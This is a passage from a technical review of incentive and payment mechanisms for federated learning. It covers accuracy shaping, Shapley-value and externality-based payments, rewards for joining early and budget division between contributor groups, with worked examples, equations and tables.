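For the contributors, accuracy shaping is worse than free-riding, because they collect more than five times the amount of data that would be best for them. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that maximising data will lead to the greatest welfare in the long term. They have in mind cases such as self-driving cars, where a better model saves the lives of people who contribute no data. This is plausible for cars, but their analysis leaves out benefits to non-contributors, so it can't show whether these benefits outweigh the contributors' costs.

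The organiser could make the same threat but ask for less data. Suppose it gave the full shared model to anyone who contributed at least 46 examples, and limited everyone else to the accuracy they could reach with their own data. If the other nine contributors gave 46 each, the tenth would do best to give 46 as well. Giving fewer would reduce its utility from 0.81 to at most 0.61, and giving more would also reduce it. The threat to withhold accuracy can therefore raise welfare if the organiser doesn't use it to get as much data as possible.

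Differences in cost affect how much each group gives. If each example costs five of the contributors 0.001 and the other five 0.002, each low-cost contributor gives about 256 examples and each high-cost contributor about 167. Both groups get the same model, which is 91% accurate. The low-cost group gives more data but still has higher utility (0.65 compared with 0.57), so contributors have a reason to find cheaper ways of collecting data.

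### More general payoffs

In practice, an improvement from 98% to 99% accuracy may be worth much more than one from 48% to 49%. Bornstein, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Realistic Mechanisms That Incentivize Federated Participation and Contribution*, extended accuracy shaping to payoffs of this kind. Their main example is

$$\phi(a) = \frac{1}{(1-a)^2} - 1,$$

which makes the first of these improvements worth 7,500 and the second 0.15. Their system, RealFM, raises accuracy just fast enough for the contributor's *payoff* to keep ahead of its costs. Contributors keep their data and send only model updates, and their data may come from different distributions.

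RealFM also accounts for the organiser's own benefit from the model. The organiser keeps a share $p_m$ of this benefit and divides the rest by the total number of examples to get a payment per example. It pays each contributor this amount for every example beyond what the contributor would have used alone. The payments cover part of the contributors' costs, so the organiser can raise accuracy more slowly and collect more data before the rule reaches its limit.

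Bornstein and colleagues prove that there is an equilibrium in which everyone uses at least as much data as they would alone and nobody is worse off. They prove that the rule draws out the most data possible, but only for payoffs that rise linearly with accuracy. They also assume that the shared model is more accurate than any model a contributor could train alone, which excludes the cases of poor fit where contributors have the most reason to leave.

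Bornstein and colleagues ran their 2023 experiments with 8 and 16 simulated devices, using handwritten digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs. In some tests they reported over 10,000 times as much contributed data as with linear payoffs, and over 100,000 times the utility. The choice of payoff probably accounts for much of the difference, since a model with 99% accuracy is worth 9,999 under their formula and 0.99 under the linear one. They trained models separately and together, measured the improvement in accuracy, and calculated how much extra data the rule would demand in return, so no device chose to use more data. They also let the organiser keep its entire benefit, so it paid nobody.

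### Rewards during training

Because federated averaging sends out the shared model in every round, contributors already have a good model by the end, and an organiser that threatens to give them a worse one has little left to withhold. Wu, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive-Aware Federated Learning with Training-Time Model Rewards*, therefore vary what contributors receive during training. In each round, a contributor gets an average of its own update and a random selection of the others' updates. The share of the others' updates that it receives is

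$$\gamma_i = \min\left\{\left(\frac{p_i}{p_{\text{ceil}}}\right)^{1-\kappa},\ 1\right\},$$

where $p_i$ is its contribution, such as its amount of data or the share of rounds it joins, and $p_{\text{ceil}}$ is a ceiling set in advance. A higher κ makes the rewards more equal. With 50 contributors, one that contributes a quarter of the ceiling gets 13 of the other 49 updates if κ is 0, 25 if it is 0.5, and all 49 if it is 1. Wu and colleagues considered comparing each contributor with the largest one instead of a fixed ceiling, but then everyone could settle on contributing equally little.

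Giving small contributors worse models can also harm large contributors. A contributor with a poor model sends back poor updates, which go into everyone else's models. Wu and colleagues could guarantee that models would approach the best achievable one only if every contributor gave the maximum. To solve this, they give each contributor a small probability *q* of receiving a good reference model in each round. Over enough rounds, all contributors get the best model, although those who contribute more get it sooner and those who leave early may never get it.

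Wu and colleagues tested the method in 2024 on 50 simulated contributors in 29 settings. In 24 of the settings, the share of contributors who got a model at least as accurate as their own was higher than or equal to the share under every other method, and in 17 of those 24 it was 100%. The weakest result was for CIFAR-10 where each contributor had only three of the ten kinds of picture. The share was 46%, compared with 2% or less under the other methods. The theoretical guarantee of individual rationality holds only if more contributions never lower accuracy, but in this test they evidently did.

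In the experiments, small contributors also ended up with less accurate models when κ was low. In a test with 100 kinds of picture, a contributor with a reward rate of about 9% ended with 4.6% accuracy when κ was 0 and 19.2% when it was 0.8. Providing the reference model with a probability of just 1% per round lowered the correlation between contribution and reward from 0.88 to 0.61. In another test, where contributors joined between half and all of the rounds, their models averaged 44% accuracy, compared with 24% for the next best method, and every contributor did at least as well as it would have alone. Wu and colleagues fixed the contributions beforehand in all these tests, so the results show that rewards can follow contributions but not that contributors would respond by giving more.

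### Rewards for joining early

Contributors may also wait to see whether others join first. Chen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Time-Aware Fairness in Data Sharing*, argue that those who join early should get better models because they take more risk and encourage others to follow. They study contributors who share data through a trusted mediator, and describe this setting as a first step towards federated learning.

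Suppose two contributors' datasets are worth 0.2 each alone and 1 together, so their Shapley values are 0.5 each. If one joins four periods after the other, dividing the latecomer's reward by five would leave it with 0.1, less than the 0.2 it could have alone. Chen and colleagues instead calculate the Shapley values for each period, treating anyone who has not yet joined as training alone, and take a weighted average. With equal weights, both contributors get 0.2 for four periods and 0.5 for the fifth, an average of 0.26.

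Because the organiser can give everyone a copy of the model, it then scales up all rewards so that the top contributor would have received the full model if everyone had joined at the start. In the example, this doubles the rewards to 0.52. The contributor who joined on time therefore loses exactly as much as the latecomer, and each gets a model worth about half as much as the one the organiser could give them. A second rule, which reduces the value of each combination of contributors according to when its last member joined, has a similar effect.

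Chen and colleagues tested both rules with three contributors (and with ten in further tests), delaying one while the other two joined at the start. On artificial data, the late contributor's data was slightly more valuable than the second's (10.58 compared with 9.43) and much more valuable than the third's (5.48). Its reward fell below the second's if it joined three or more periods late when timing had moderate weight, or two or more when timing had more weight, but it always stayed above the third's. The delay also lowered the other two contributors' rewards. On Californian house prices, where the datasets differed more in value (83, 57 and 27), no delay changed the ranking of rewards. In both cases, every contributor's reward was always worth more than their own data.

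These rewards make sense if contributors are waiting strategically. But Chen and colleagues also mention hospitals that join late because they have to standardise their records and obtain patients' consent. A hospital with few staff for this work would get a worse model, and so would its partners. The rules make an exception for contributors without whom the model would be worthless, but a small hospital is unlikely to be one of them.

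### Groups that get worse models

Karimireddy and colleagues assume that contributors can always collect more data, but a small clinic may have too few patients to do so. If one of the ten contributors in the earlier example had only 80 records, it would get a model with 73% accuracy, the same as it could train alone, even though its records would help train a model with 91% accuracy for the others. With 150 records, its model would have 80% accuracy. Giving it the full model would not harm the others unless they competed with it.

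High-cost groups are in a similar position if the organiser can't check costs. In the example with two cost levels, the organiser asks each high-cost contributor for only 167 examples. A low-cost contributor that claimed to have high costs would therefore get nearly the same model for much less work. To prevent this, Karimireddy and colleagues make the high-cost offer less attractive. If both cost levels are equally likely, a high-cost contributor gives 78 examples and gets 73% accuracy, compared with 70% if it trains alone. The low-cost group gets about 90%.

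Sim and colleagues let the organiser choose how unequal the models should be. If $\phi_i$ is contributor *i*'s Shapley value, $\phi^*$ the largest Shapley value and $v_N$ the value of the full model, contributor *i* gets a model worth

$$r_i = \left(\frac{\phi_i}{\phi^*}\right)^{\rho} v_N.$$

In the paper's example, one contributor's data is worth 7, another's is worth 5, and the two together are worth 8, which gives Shapley values of 5 and 3. If ρ is 1, rewards are proportional to Shapley values, and the second contributor gets a model worth 4.8, less than the 5 it would have alone. It does at least as well as it would alone only if ρ is about 0.92 or lower. It gets 6.2 if ρ is 0.5, and the full 8 if ρ is 0. The first contributor gets 8 in every case, so a higher ρ only reduces the second's reward. The argument for a higher ρ is that contributors with good data may not join otherwise, especially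 if they compete with the others.

One defence of unequal models is that individual rationality leaves no contributor worse off than it would be alone, but this guarantee depends on how the organiser measures a model's value. The defence also notes that without the large contributors, the small ones might have no shared model at all. Sim and colleagues measured value by how much the data reduced uncertainty about the model's parameters. In their tests on diabetes and house prices, about 15% of the rewarded models predicted worse than the contributor's own, even though they were worth more by this measure.

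The guarantee also covers contributors but not the people they serve. In *Fairness in Federated Learning*, a review of 121 papers, Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025) object that a hospital may contribute little because it lacks resources, and that its patients are then harmed by the worse model. Of the 26 papers they found on rewarding contributors according to their contribution, only one included experiments on data relevant to its stated application.

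Unequal rewards may eventually reduce participation too. *Fair yet Asymptotically Equal Collaborative Learning* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2023) observes that such schemes increase the advantage of contributors who already have more resources, which discourages those with fewer. It proposes rewards that reflect contributions at first and become equal over time. Wu and colleagues' reference models have the same long-run effect. Under accuracy shaping with known costs, everyone gets full accuracy once they have contributed enough, but this doesn't help a clinic that runs out of records before then. Withholding accuracy from such a clinic can't produce more data, so the organiser could give it the full model without weakening anyone else's incentive, provided the organiser can tell contributors who have no more data from those who are holding it back.

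## Payments between participants

If contributors can pay one another, the organiser can give everyone the full model and reward contributions with money. Under budget balance, contributors who gain a lot from the model pay those who add a lot to it. The payments must lead contributors to supply the right amount of data and leave everyone at least as well off as they would be training alone, but some payment rules do neither.

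### Paying for more rounds of training

*An Incentive Mechanism for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Tang and Wong, 2021) studies organisations that train a model together before a deadline. Each has a fixed dataset and chooses how much computing power to use. A round ends only when the slowest organisation has finished, so they all complete the same number of rounds. Each extra round improves the model less than the last and adds to the cost of servers, electricity and communication. An organisation that earns little from a better model wants few rounds, and it can hold up others that earn a lot.

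Tang and Wong treat the trained model as a *public good*. No organisation can stop another from using it, and use by one leaves no less for the rest. Under their rule, each organisation *n* sends the organiser two numbers: the number of rounds it wants and a price per round, $\pi_n$. The organiser runs the average of the requested numbers, $\bar r$, and pays organisation *n*

$$m_n = \bar r\,(\pi_{n+1} - \pi_{n+2}).$$

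The organisations are numbered in a circle, so the first follows the last. Across all the payments, each price is added once and subtracted once, so the payments sum to zero. With three or more organisations, none can change its own payment per round, because that payment depends only on the prices two others have sent.

At equilibrium, all the organisations want the same number of rounds, given what they pay or receive. For each organisation, the benefit of one more round plus the payment it receives for that round (negative if it pays) equals its cost. The payments sum to zero across the organisations, so the total benefit of one more round equals the total cost, and welfare is at its highest.

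Suppose *r* rounds are worth $4\sqrt r$ to organisation A and $16\sqrt r$ each to B and C, and each round costs each organisation 1. Without payments, A would want 4 rounds, and B and C would want 64. Welfare is highest at 36 rounds. For those 36 rounds, A receives two thirds per round, or 24 in total, and B and C pay 12 each. A then has a utility of 12, compared with −12 for 36 rounds without payments, and B and C have 48 each.

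Tang and Wong count this as individually rational under the weaker test, which requires only that nobody's utility is below zero. But if the others can't stop A from using the model, A may prefer to stay out. If B and C still ran 36 rounds and the model were just as good without A's data, A's utility would be 24 instead of 12.

In simulations with ten organisations and pictures of handwritten digits, the five organisations that valued an improvement at 16 dollars per unit paid the five that valued it at 4. When all ten valued it at 10 dollars, nobody paid anything. Tang and Wong also describe a procedure in which the organisations repeatedly revise their two numbers until they reach the equilibrium, without revealing their earnings or costs. Their proof that the procedure reaches the equilibrium assumes that every organisation follows it.

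### Sharing the cost of data

In the 2023 model of Murhekar and colleagues, contributors choose how much data to give, and payments depend on what the data cost them. Contributor *i* receives

$$p_i(s) = \lambda\Big(c_i(s_i) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} c_j(s_j)\Big).$$

A contributor whose costs are above the average of the others' costs receives a fraction λ of the difference, and one whose costs are below it pays the same fraction. The payments always sum to zero.

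If a unit of data costs everyone the same, the best λ is $1 - 1/n$, and each contributor then bears one *n*-th of the total cost, whoever supplies the data. In the earlier example of ten identical contributors, λ is 0.9, and the contributors supply the best amount, 30.6 units in total, as they do when the organiser pays 0.009 per unit. If each gives 3.06 units, nobody pays or receives anything. A contributor that gave nothing would pay 0.028, and its utility would fall from 0.9378 to 0.9374. Without the payments, its utility would have risen to 0.965.

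Murhekar and colleagues prove that if everyone gives some data at equilibrium, the equilibrium maximises every p-mean, from the average utility to the utility of the worst-off. When contributors split the cost equally, each one's utility depends only on the total amount of data. If they all give some, the equilibrium total is the best one for each of them, so the weight each contributor gets doesn't change which total is best. These measures ranked the outcomes of the two-group example differently because the groups there bore different costs.

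The theorem assumes that costs are proportional to the amount of data, that the organiser knows these costs, and that benefits depend only on the total amount of data, not on who provides it. Murhekar and colleagues also state it for contributors with different costs per unit, with λ as the solution of a quadratic equation, but in that case it fails for the sum of utilities. If everyone gives data and one contributor's data is cheaper than another's, the cheaper contributor could supply a unit in place of the other, which would reduce the total cost without changing anyone's benefit.

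The payments can still work well with unequal costs. In the two-group example, where a unit of data costs five for group 1 and four for group 2, the formula gives a λ of 4/9. Group 2 then supplies 0.67 units, while group 1 supplies nothing but pays 1.19. Welfare is within 0.01 of the maximum, whereas without payments it is 0.34 below. Group 2's utility rises from 4.00 to 5.02, and group 1's falls from 6.00 to 5.32, still well above the 3.53 it could have alone. Murhekar and colleagues consider it a mild assumption that everyone gives some data, because an organiser can exclude those who give none. In this example, that would exclude group 1, whose payment covers 44% of the cost of group 2's data.

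Murhekar and colleagues tested the payments with 10 simulated contributors on handwritten digits and 100 on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Each contributor had 100 training images, at a cost of 0.005 per image used. Total utility was lowest under plain federated averaging, where everyone used all their images. It rose by 9% on digits and 24% on photographs when contributors could choose how many images to use, and payments added a further 2% and 4%. Most of the improvement in these tests came from letting contributors use fewer images.

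### Payments based on the Shapley value

A contributor with valuable data may feel that its reward should reflect what the data is worth to others and not what it cost to supply. Murhekar, Song and colleagues (2025), in *You Get What You Give*, introduced a budget-balanced payment based on the Shapley value. Here a contributor's added value is the increase in everyone's total benefit when it adds its data, averaged over all orders of joining. As Alkarmi and colleagues write it, with $A(s) = \sum_j a_j(s)$ for the total benefit,

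$$\varphi_i(s) = \frac1n \sum_{X \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|X|}^{-1}\Big[A(s[X\cup\{i\}]) - A(s[X])\Big].$$

Here *N* is the set of all contributors, *X* is any group of them that does not include *i*, and $s[X]$ means that only the members of *X* have added their data. The total *A* includes the benefits of all contributors, even those who have not yet added their data.

The Shapley value is popular because it is the only measure that meets four conditions, which *Rewarding the Heroes* (2026) lists. The contributors' values add up to the total benefit. Contributors who add the same amount get the same value, and those who add nothing get nothing. If the total benefit is the sum of two parts, each contributor's value is the sum of its values for the parts. The drawback is that an exact calculation requires the benefit for every possible subset of contributors. There are over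 a million subsets for 20 contributors, which *Rewarding the Heroes* gives as the approximate practical limit. Methods that sample only some of the orders in which contributors could join still need thousands of training or test runs.

The payment tops up a contributor's own benefit to its Shapley value, or takes away the excess:

$$p_i(s) = \varphi_i(s) - a_i(s).$$

With these payments, a contributor's utility is its Shapley value minus its costs. The payments sum to zero because the Shapley values add up to the total benefit. Murhekar, Song and colleagues call the result reciprocal fairness, because each contributor gets as much as it adds.

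This rule draws out too much data. Welfare is highest if contributors stop when another unit is worth as much to everyone as it costs, given all the data already in the federation. But the Shapley value averages over all orders of joining, including those in which a contributor comes first and its data is worth far more. In the ten-contributor example, if each gives *s* units, one more unit raises a contributor's Shapley value by the left side of

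$$\sum_{k=1}^{10} \frac{1}{(1+ks)^2} = 0.01 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s \approx 11.7.$$

The *k*-th term covers the orders in which the contributor comes *k*-th. When each contributor supplies 11.7 units, one more unit costs 0.01. It would be worth 0.062 to a federation with no other contributors, but only 0.0007 to the real one. The table compares the outcomes.

| Arrangement | Data from each | Benefit to each | Utility of each | Welfare |
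|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone trains alone | 9 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 8.10 |
| Shared model, no payments | 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.891 | 8.91 |
| Shapley payments | 11.7 | **0.992** | 0.875 | 8.75 |
| Highest welfare | 3.06 | 0.968 | 0.938 | **9.38** |

With Shapley payments, welfare is lower than if the contributors had free-ridden. They get the best model but pay too much for it.

Alkarmi and colleagues prove that Shapley payments never maximise welfare at an equilibrium where every contributor gives some but not all of its data. At such an equilibrium, at least one contributor gives more than it would at any welfare maximum. They also calculated equilibria for three identical contributors with seven cost levels and three benefit curves. Shapley payments led to more data and lower welfare in every case, and the gap was widest where benefits rose fastest with data.

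### Payments based on externalities

Alkarmi and colleagues compare the Shapley rule with a rule they adapted from the economics of public goods. Under the second rule, each contributor proposes an amount of data for every member of the federation and a price for each member's data. The organiser combines the proposals so that no contributor can influence the prices they face. At equilibrium, contributors pay a price per unit of useful data equal to the value to them of one more unit, and they recover their own costs.

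Let $d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}s_j$ be the amount of data available to *i*, weighted by how useful it is to *i*. The benefit is then $1 - (1+d_i)^{-\beta}$, as before. If a unit of data costs *i* an amount $\gamma_i$, the payment is

$$p_i = \gamma_i s_i - d_i \cdot \frac{\beta}{(1+d_i)^{\beta+1}}.$$

The fraction is the value to *i* of one more useful unit. In the ten-contributor example, β is 1, each contributor gives 3.06 units, and $d_i$ is 30.6. The organiser refunds each contributor's cost of 0.0306 and charges them 30.6 × 0.001 = 0.0306, so net payments are zero.

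Contributors still have a reason to give the right amount of data when no money changes hands, because each one's net payment of zero is the amount it receives minus the amount it owes. Each contributor in effect receives 0.009 for every unit of its own data and pays 0.001 for every unit of the others'. If it gave one unit less, it would save 0.01 in costs but lose the same amount, 0.009 in payment and 0.001 in benefit.

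Alkarmi and colleagues prove that every equilibrium under this rule has the highest possible welfare, provided that each contributor's data is useful to at least three members of the federation, counting the contributor itself. Unlike Tang and Wong, who studied a similar rule, they did not design a procedure that would lead contributors to the equilibrium. In their tests, they calculated the best amounts directly.

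### Contributors with different data

Unlike Tang and Wong, Alkarmi and colleagues assume that the organiser can exclude non-members from the model, so a contributor who does not join must train alone. Both rules leave everyone at least as well off as training alone if contributors are identical, but only externality payments guarantee this if their data differ.

Under externality payments, the cost refund cancels the contributor's costs. When β is 1, what remains of its utility is

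$$u_i = \Big(\frac{d_i}{1+d_i}\Big)^2,$$

which depends only on how much useful data the contributor has access to. A contributor training alone has the same formula with its own data in place of $d_i$. Alone, it would stop when another unit was worth no more to it than the cost. The amounts that maximise welfare also take account of what the unit is worth to others, so they never leave the contributor with less useful data than it would have collected for itself. Its utility is therefore at least as high as before. The proof assumes that nobody's data harms anyone and that every contributor gives some data but not all it has.

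Shapley payments can overcharge a contributor whose data is useful to few others. Suppose that A's data is useful to both A and B, while B's is useful only to B, and a unit costs each of them 0.01. (The full externality rule requires more beneficiaries than this, so the last row of the table only applies its prices.)

| Arrangement | Data from A | Data from B | B pays A | Utility of A | Utility of B | Welfare |
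|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each trains alone | 9 | 9 | – | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.62 |
| Together, no payments | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.71 |
| Shapley payments | 12.1 | 6.6 | 0.50 | **1.31** | 0.38 | 1.69 |
| Externality payments | 13.1 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.86 | **1.73** |

Under the Shapley rule, B pays 0.50 for access to data that raises its benefit by only 0.08. B pays this much because A comes first in half the orders of joining and then gets the credit for nearly everything B could learn, even though B could have learned most of it from its own data. B would do much better alone, and if it leaves, A loses the payment. To keep B, the organiser would have to give it at least 0.43 in advance, either from outside funds or from A.

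Alkarmi and colleagues found similar cases of contributors losing out in groups of three, even when everyone's data was useful to everyone else. Some of those who lost out had data that was valuable to another member. Shapley payments aren't based on what the data cost, so they don't always cover that cost.

Externality payments avoid this, but they can seem unfair to A. All the data in the last row is A's, so A's Shapley value is the entire benefit of 1.86. A's combined benefit and payment is 0.995, or 54% of that value. B has a Shapley value of zero but the same utility as A. Alkarmi and colleagues measure *reciprocity* by dividing what each contributor receives by its Shapley value and taking the lowest ratio. Every ratio is 1 under Shapley payments. The table gives their results for externality payments among three contributors.

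| How useful the data is | Contributor 1 | Contributor 2 | Contributor 3 | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally useful to everyone | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Useful to everyone, but unequally | 0.995 | 1.390 | 0.801 | 0.801 |
| Unequally useful, and 1's data harms 2 | 0.915 | 3.375 | 0.678 | 0.678 |

When contributors' data differ, the organiser has to choose between the two aims. Alkarmi and colleagues suggest that unequal rewards may be acceptable for the sake of higher welfare if everyone does better than alone. But contributor 3 could reasonably object to receiving two thirds of what it adds while contributor 2 receives more than three times as much. In a federation of competitors, that objection could matter more than the guarantee.

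Alkarmi and colleagues also tested the rules using measured accuracy instead of the benefit formula. Three simulated contributors each held 400 images of handwritten digits, spread evenly over the ten digits. When each image cost 0.001, both rules produced similar accuracy and welfare, and all three did better than they would have alone. When each image cost 0.01, Shapley payments led to slightly higher accuracy but lower welfare, and some contributors would have done better alone. Welfare was even lower if those contributors opted out.

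This last result conflicts with the theorem that identical contributors never lose from Shapley payments. The theorem applies to equilibria, and the simulated contributors may never have reached one because they kept changing how much they contributed. The test supports the claim about welfare more strongly than the claim about who would leave.

### Data that harms others

When data fit poorly, or a contributor adds noise to its data to protect privacy, one contributor's data can make the model worse for another. In the benefit formula, $w_{ki}$ is then negative, meaning that *i*'s data harms *k*. For small changes, the effect of *i*'s data on all the others together is proportional to

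$$T_i = \sum_{k\neq i} \frac{w_{ki}}{(1+d_k)^{\beta+1}}.$$

Alkarmi and colleagues prove that under externality payments, a contributor *i* does at least as well as it would alone if $T_i$ is zero or positive, and worse if $T_i$ is negative. They assume that everyone gives some data and that the data available to *i* does not harm *i* on balance. A contributor whose data does more harm than good therefore has a reason to leave, so the organiser doesn't have to expel it.

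Under Shapley payments, whether a contributor stays also depends on how the others' data affects it. Alkarmi and colleagues calculated this for a federation of four in which three members' data was fully useful to one another. When the three members' data slightly harmed the fourth member, it received compensation and stayed even if its own data mildly harmed them. When their data slightly helped the fourth member, it had to pay and stayed only if its own data was somewhat useful to them. In that case, a contributor with harmless but useless data would leave, like B in the earlier example, even if its membership raised welfare.

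The externality rule handles harmful data better, but it may disadvantage small groups with unusual data. A hospital's records may harm the shared model only because its patients differ from everyone else's. The hospital would then have to pay for the harm and would probably leave, and its patients would lose any benefit from the others' data. Both calculations assume that a member contributes some data, so neither covers the option of giving the hospital the model without using its records.

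### Contributors who need a set accuracy

Equilibria are easier to find when benefits rise smoothly with data. In *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, Procaccia, Shao and Shapira study contributors who need their error to stay below a target ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Reaching the target is worth 1 to each contributor, and a more accurate model is worth nothing extra. Each could reach the target alone at a cost below 1. Because contributors care about accuracy on their own kind of data, it matters who supplies the samples. When Procaccia and colleagues trained models on a fixed number of characters from two people's handwriting, the error on one person's handwriting fell steadily as that person's share of the characters rose.

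With targets of this kind, there may be no equilibrium in which each contributor gives a fixed amount, as in the three-contributor example from Blum and colleagues. An equilibrium always exists if contributors can choose amounts at random, but this is not very practical for hospitals planning their data collection.

Even when an equilibrium without randomising exists, it can be very wasteful. Suppose that 98% of Alice's data is of one kind and 2% is of another, and that Bob's data is the reverse. Both need an error below 1% with a probability of 95%, so each needs at least one example of both kinds. If each gives one sample, they have both kinds with a probability of 96%. But it is also an equilibrium for Bob to give nothing, and Alice then needs 149 samples to be 95% sure of getting the kind that is rare in her data.

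Alice and Bob could at least settle on the better equilibrium. In another case that Procaccia and colleagues construct, even the best equilibrium is wasteful. Either all of Alice's many kinds of example have the label 0, or exactly one has the label 1. Bob occasionally sees an example whose label reveals which of these is true. His model is accurate enough without it, so he gives nothing, and Alice has to check every kind. If Bob collected enough samples to find his rare example, Alice would need to search only when there was something to find, and could stop once she had found it. The best equilibrium then requires more samples than the best plan by a factor of roughly

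$$\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

The factor has no upper limit, but it grows slowly. If δ is 5%, the factor is about 2.5 for a target error of 1% and 4.1 for a target of 0.01%.

An organiser could avoid this waste by telling each contributor how many samples to give, but finding the plan that uses the fewest samples is hard even with complete information. Procaccia and colleagues prove that checking whether a given number of samples is enough is NP-hard, even for one contributor. A fast method that worked in every case would therefore also solve many other problems that have no known fast method. Each sample rules out some of the wrong models, and it is hard to choose a small set of samples that rules out all of them.

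They therefore use an approximation. Take any two candidate models that differ too much on somebody's data, and let $q_i$ be the share of *i*'s data on which they disagree. If contributor *i* gives $m_i$ samples, the probability that none of the samples tells the two models apart is

$$\prod_i (1-q_i)^{m_i}.$$

Any plan that works must keep this probability at or below δ for every such pair. If there are *H* candidate models, keeping it below δ/*H* is enough. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of the $m_i$, each multiplied by a constant. Minimising the total cost is then a *linear program*, which computers can solve quickly. Apart from rounding, the resulting plan costs at most $\ln(H/\delta)/\ln(1/\delta)$ times the minimum. In a test on handwritten characters, it required 1.67 times the smallest possible number of samples with 5 candidate models and 4.24 times with 25. The guarantee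 is considerably weaker for model types with infinitely many candidates.

The organiser then pays each contributor the cost of its samples, plus a constant that may be zero or negative:

$$p_i = c_i m_i + C_i.$$

Here $c_i$ is the cost per sample. The organiser has to know this cost and be able to make contributors supply the amounts it sets. A contributor that reaches its target has a utility of $1 + C_i$ however much data it gives, so it has no incentive to misreport its data to get a smaller request. Procaccia and colleagues show that, with two contributors and under some technical conditions, no other payment based on the amounts given removes the incentive to misreport.

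If the constants are zero, the organiser pays the entire cost of the data with outside money. It can recover some of this through negative constants, which work as membership fees, or by charging those who later use the model. If a sample costs 0.005, Alice and Bob would each spend about 0.75 alone, and a fee of 0.005 each would pay for the two samples they need together. But a fee cannot depend on what the contributor reports about its own data, so the organiser cannot simply raise everyone's fees afterwards to cover a shortfall. The organiser also pays for any unnecessary samples the linear program calls for, which would have made the bill more than four times the minimum in the test with 25 candidate models.

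## Dividing a fixed budget between groups

Phone owners usually cannot pay one another for taking part, so the organiser has to find the money elsewhere and decide how much to offer each group. People join if the offer covers their costs. The same budget can therefore produce federations of quite different size and make-up, depending on how the organiser divides it.

### Four ways to spend the same money

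The following example is invented for this report. Group A has 80 members, whose costs of joining are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Group B has 20 members, whose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 3, perhaps because they have older phones and slower connections. Everyone will get the finished model whether or not they join, so the payment is their only reason to join. The organiser has a budget of 20 and offers everyone within a group the same payment. Members join if their cost is below the offer.

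An offer of *p* to group A attracts a share *p* of its members. That is 80*p* people, who each receive *p*, so the organiser spends $80p^2$. The same offer to group B attracts only a third of that share, and the organiser spends $20p^2/3$. If it makes the same offer to everyone, the budget runs out where

$$80p^2 + \frac{20p^2}{3} = 20 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.48.$$

This division of the budget brings in 48% of A and 16% of B, or 41.6 people on average. The table compares it with three others. The last two columns show the average gain per member, meaning payments minus costs, counting those who stay out as zero.

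| Rule | Offer to A | Offer to B | Share of A | Share of B | People | Gain in A | Gain in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One payment for all | 0.48 | 0.48 | 48% | 16% | **41.6** | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Spending in proportion to group size | 0.45 | 0.77 | 45% | 26% | 40.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Equal participation | 0.38 | 1.13 | 38% | 38% | 37.8 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Equal spending | 0.35 | 1.22 | 35% | 41% | 36.4 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

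Each rule equalises only one of payment, participation and average gain. Under one payment for all, the average member of A gains three times as much as the average member of B, and equal participation reverses this ratio. Spending in proportion to group size gives both groups the same average gain, even though a much smaller share of B joins. The gains are equal because costs in each group are spread evenly from zero, so half of what the organiser spends on a group covers its members' costs and the other half is their gain.

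In this example, some members of group B have costs close to zero, which helps the group. If every member of B had a cost of at least 0.5, offering everyone the same payment would attract none of them.

### The division with the highest welfare

Suppose that each joiner from group *g* adds a constant value $b_g$ to everyone's benefit together. The group has $N_g$ members, its highest cost is $h_g$, and the organiser offers $p_g$. As long as no group is full, a share $p_g/h_g$ of the group joins at an average cost of $p_g/2$. The organiser's problem is to maximise

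$$\sum_g \frac{N_g\,p_g}{h_g}\Big(b_g - \frac{p_g}{2}\Big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_g \frac{N_g\,p_g^2}{h_g} = 20.$$

Let λ be the additional welfare that one more unit of budget would bring. Setting the derivative for each group to zero gives

$$b_g - p_g - 2\lambda p_g = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_g = \frac{b_g}{1+2\lambda}, \qquad \frac{p_g}{h_g} = \frac{b_g}{(1+2\lambda)\,h_g}.$$

Since λ is the same for both groups, payments should be proportional to *b*, and participation should be proportional to *b* divided by the group's highest cost. Higher costs alone don't justify offering a group more. If joiners from A and B are equally valuable, it is best to offer both groups the same payment, and B's participation should be a third of A's. Equal participation is best only if a joiner from B adds three times as much as a joiner from A.

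The next table shows welfare under each rule when a joiner from A is worth 1. Every division that uses the whole budget costs the joiners 10 in total, so differences in welfare come only from the benefits.

| Rule | B's joiners worth 1 | Worth 2 | Worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One payment for all | **31.6** | 34.8 | 38.0 |
| Spending in proportion to group size | 30.9 | 36.1 | 41.3 |
| Equal participation | 27.8 | 35.4 | **42.9** |
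| Equal spending | 26.4 | 34.6 | 42.8 |
| Best possible division | 31.6 | 36.2 | 42.9 |

Equal participation gives higher welfare than one payment once a joiner from B is worth about 1.9 times as much as a joiner from A. Spending in proportion to group size is a low-risk choice for an organiser who knows these values only roughly, because it comes within 4% of the best division in all three columns.

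In practice, each additional joiner usually adds less than the last. The rule still holds if $b_g$ stands for the value of one more joiner at the chosen level of participation. If data from the two groups is interchangeable, this value falls equally for both, and offering everyone the same payment remains best. If instead each group benefits only from its own members' data, and every doubling of that data is worth the same to each member, the value of one more joiner is inversely proportional to the group's participation. Spending in proportion to group size then gives the highest welfare.

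### Who joins within each group

Even when groups participate equally, the members who join may not be representative. The 38% of each group who join are those with the lowest costs, and their data may differ from everyone else's. *The Privacy Paradox and Optimal Bias-Variance Trade-offs in Data Acquisition* (Liao, Su and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem for an organiser that buys data to estimate a statistic, such as an average, rather than to train a shared model. In one example, a healthcare platform asks users for their weight and hears mainly from those who weigh less.

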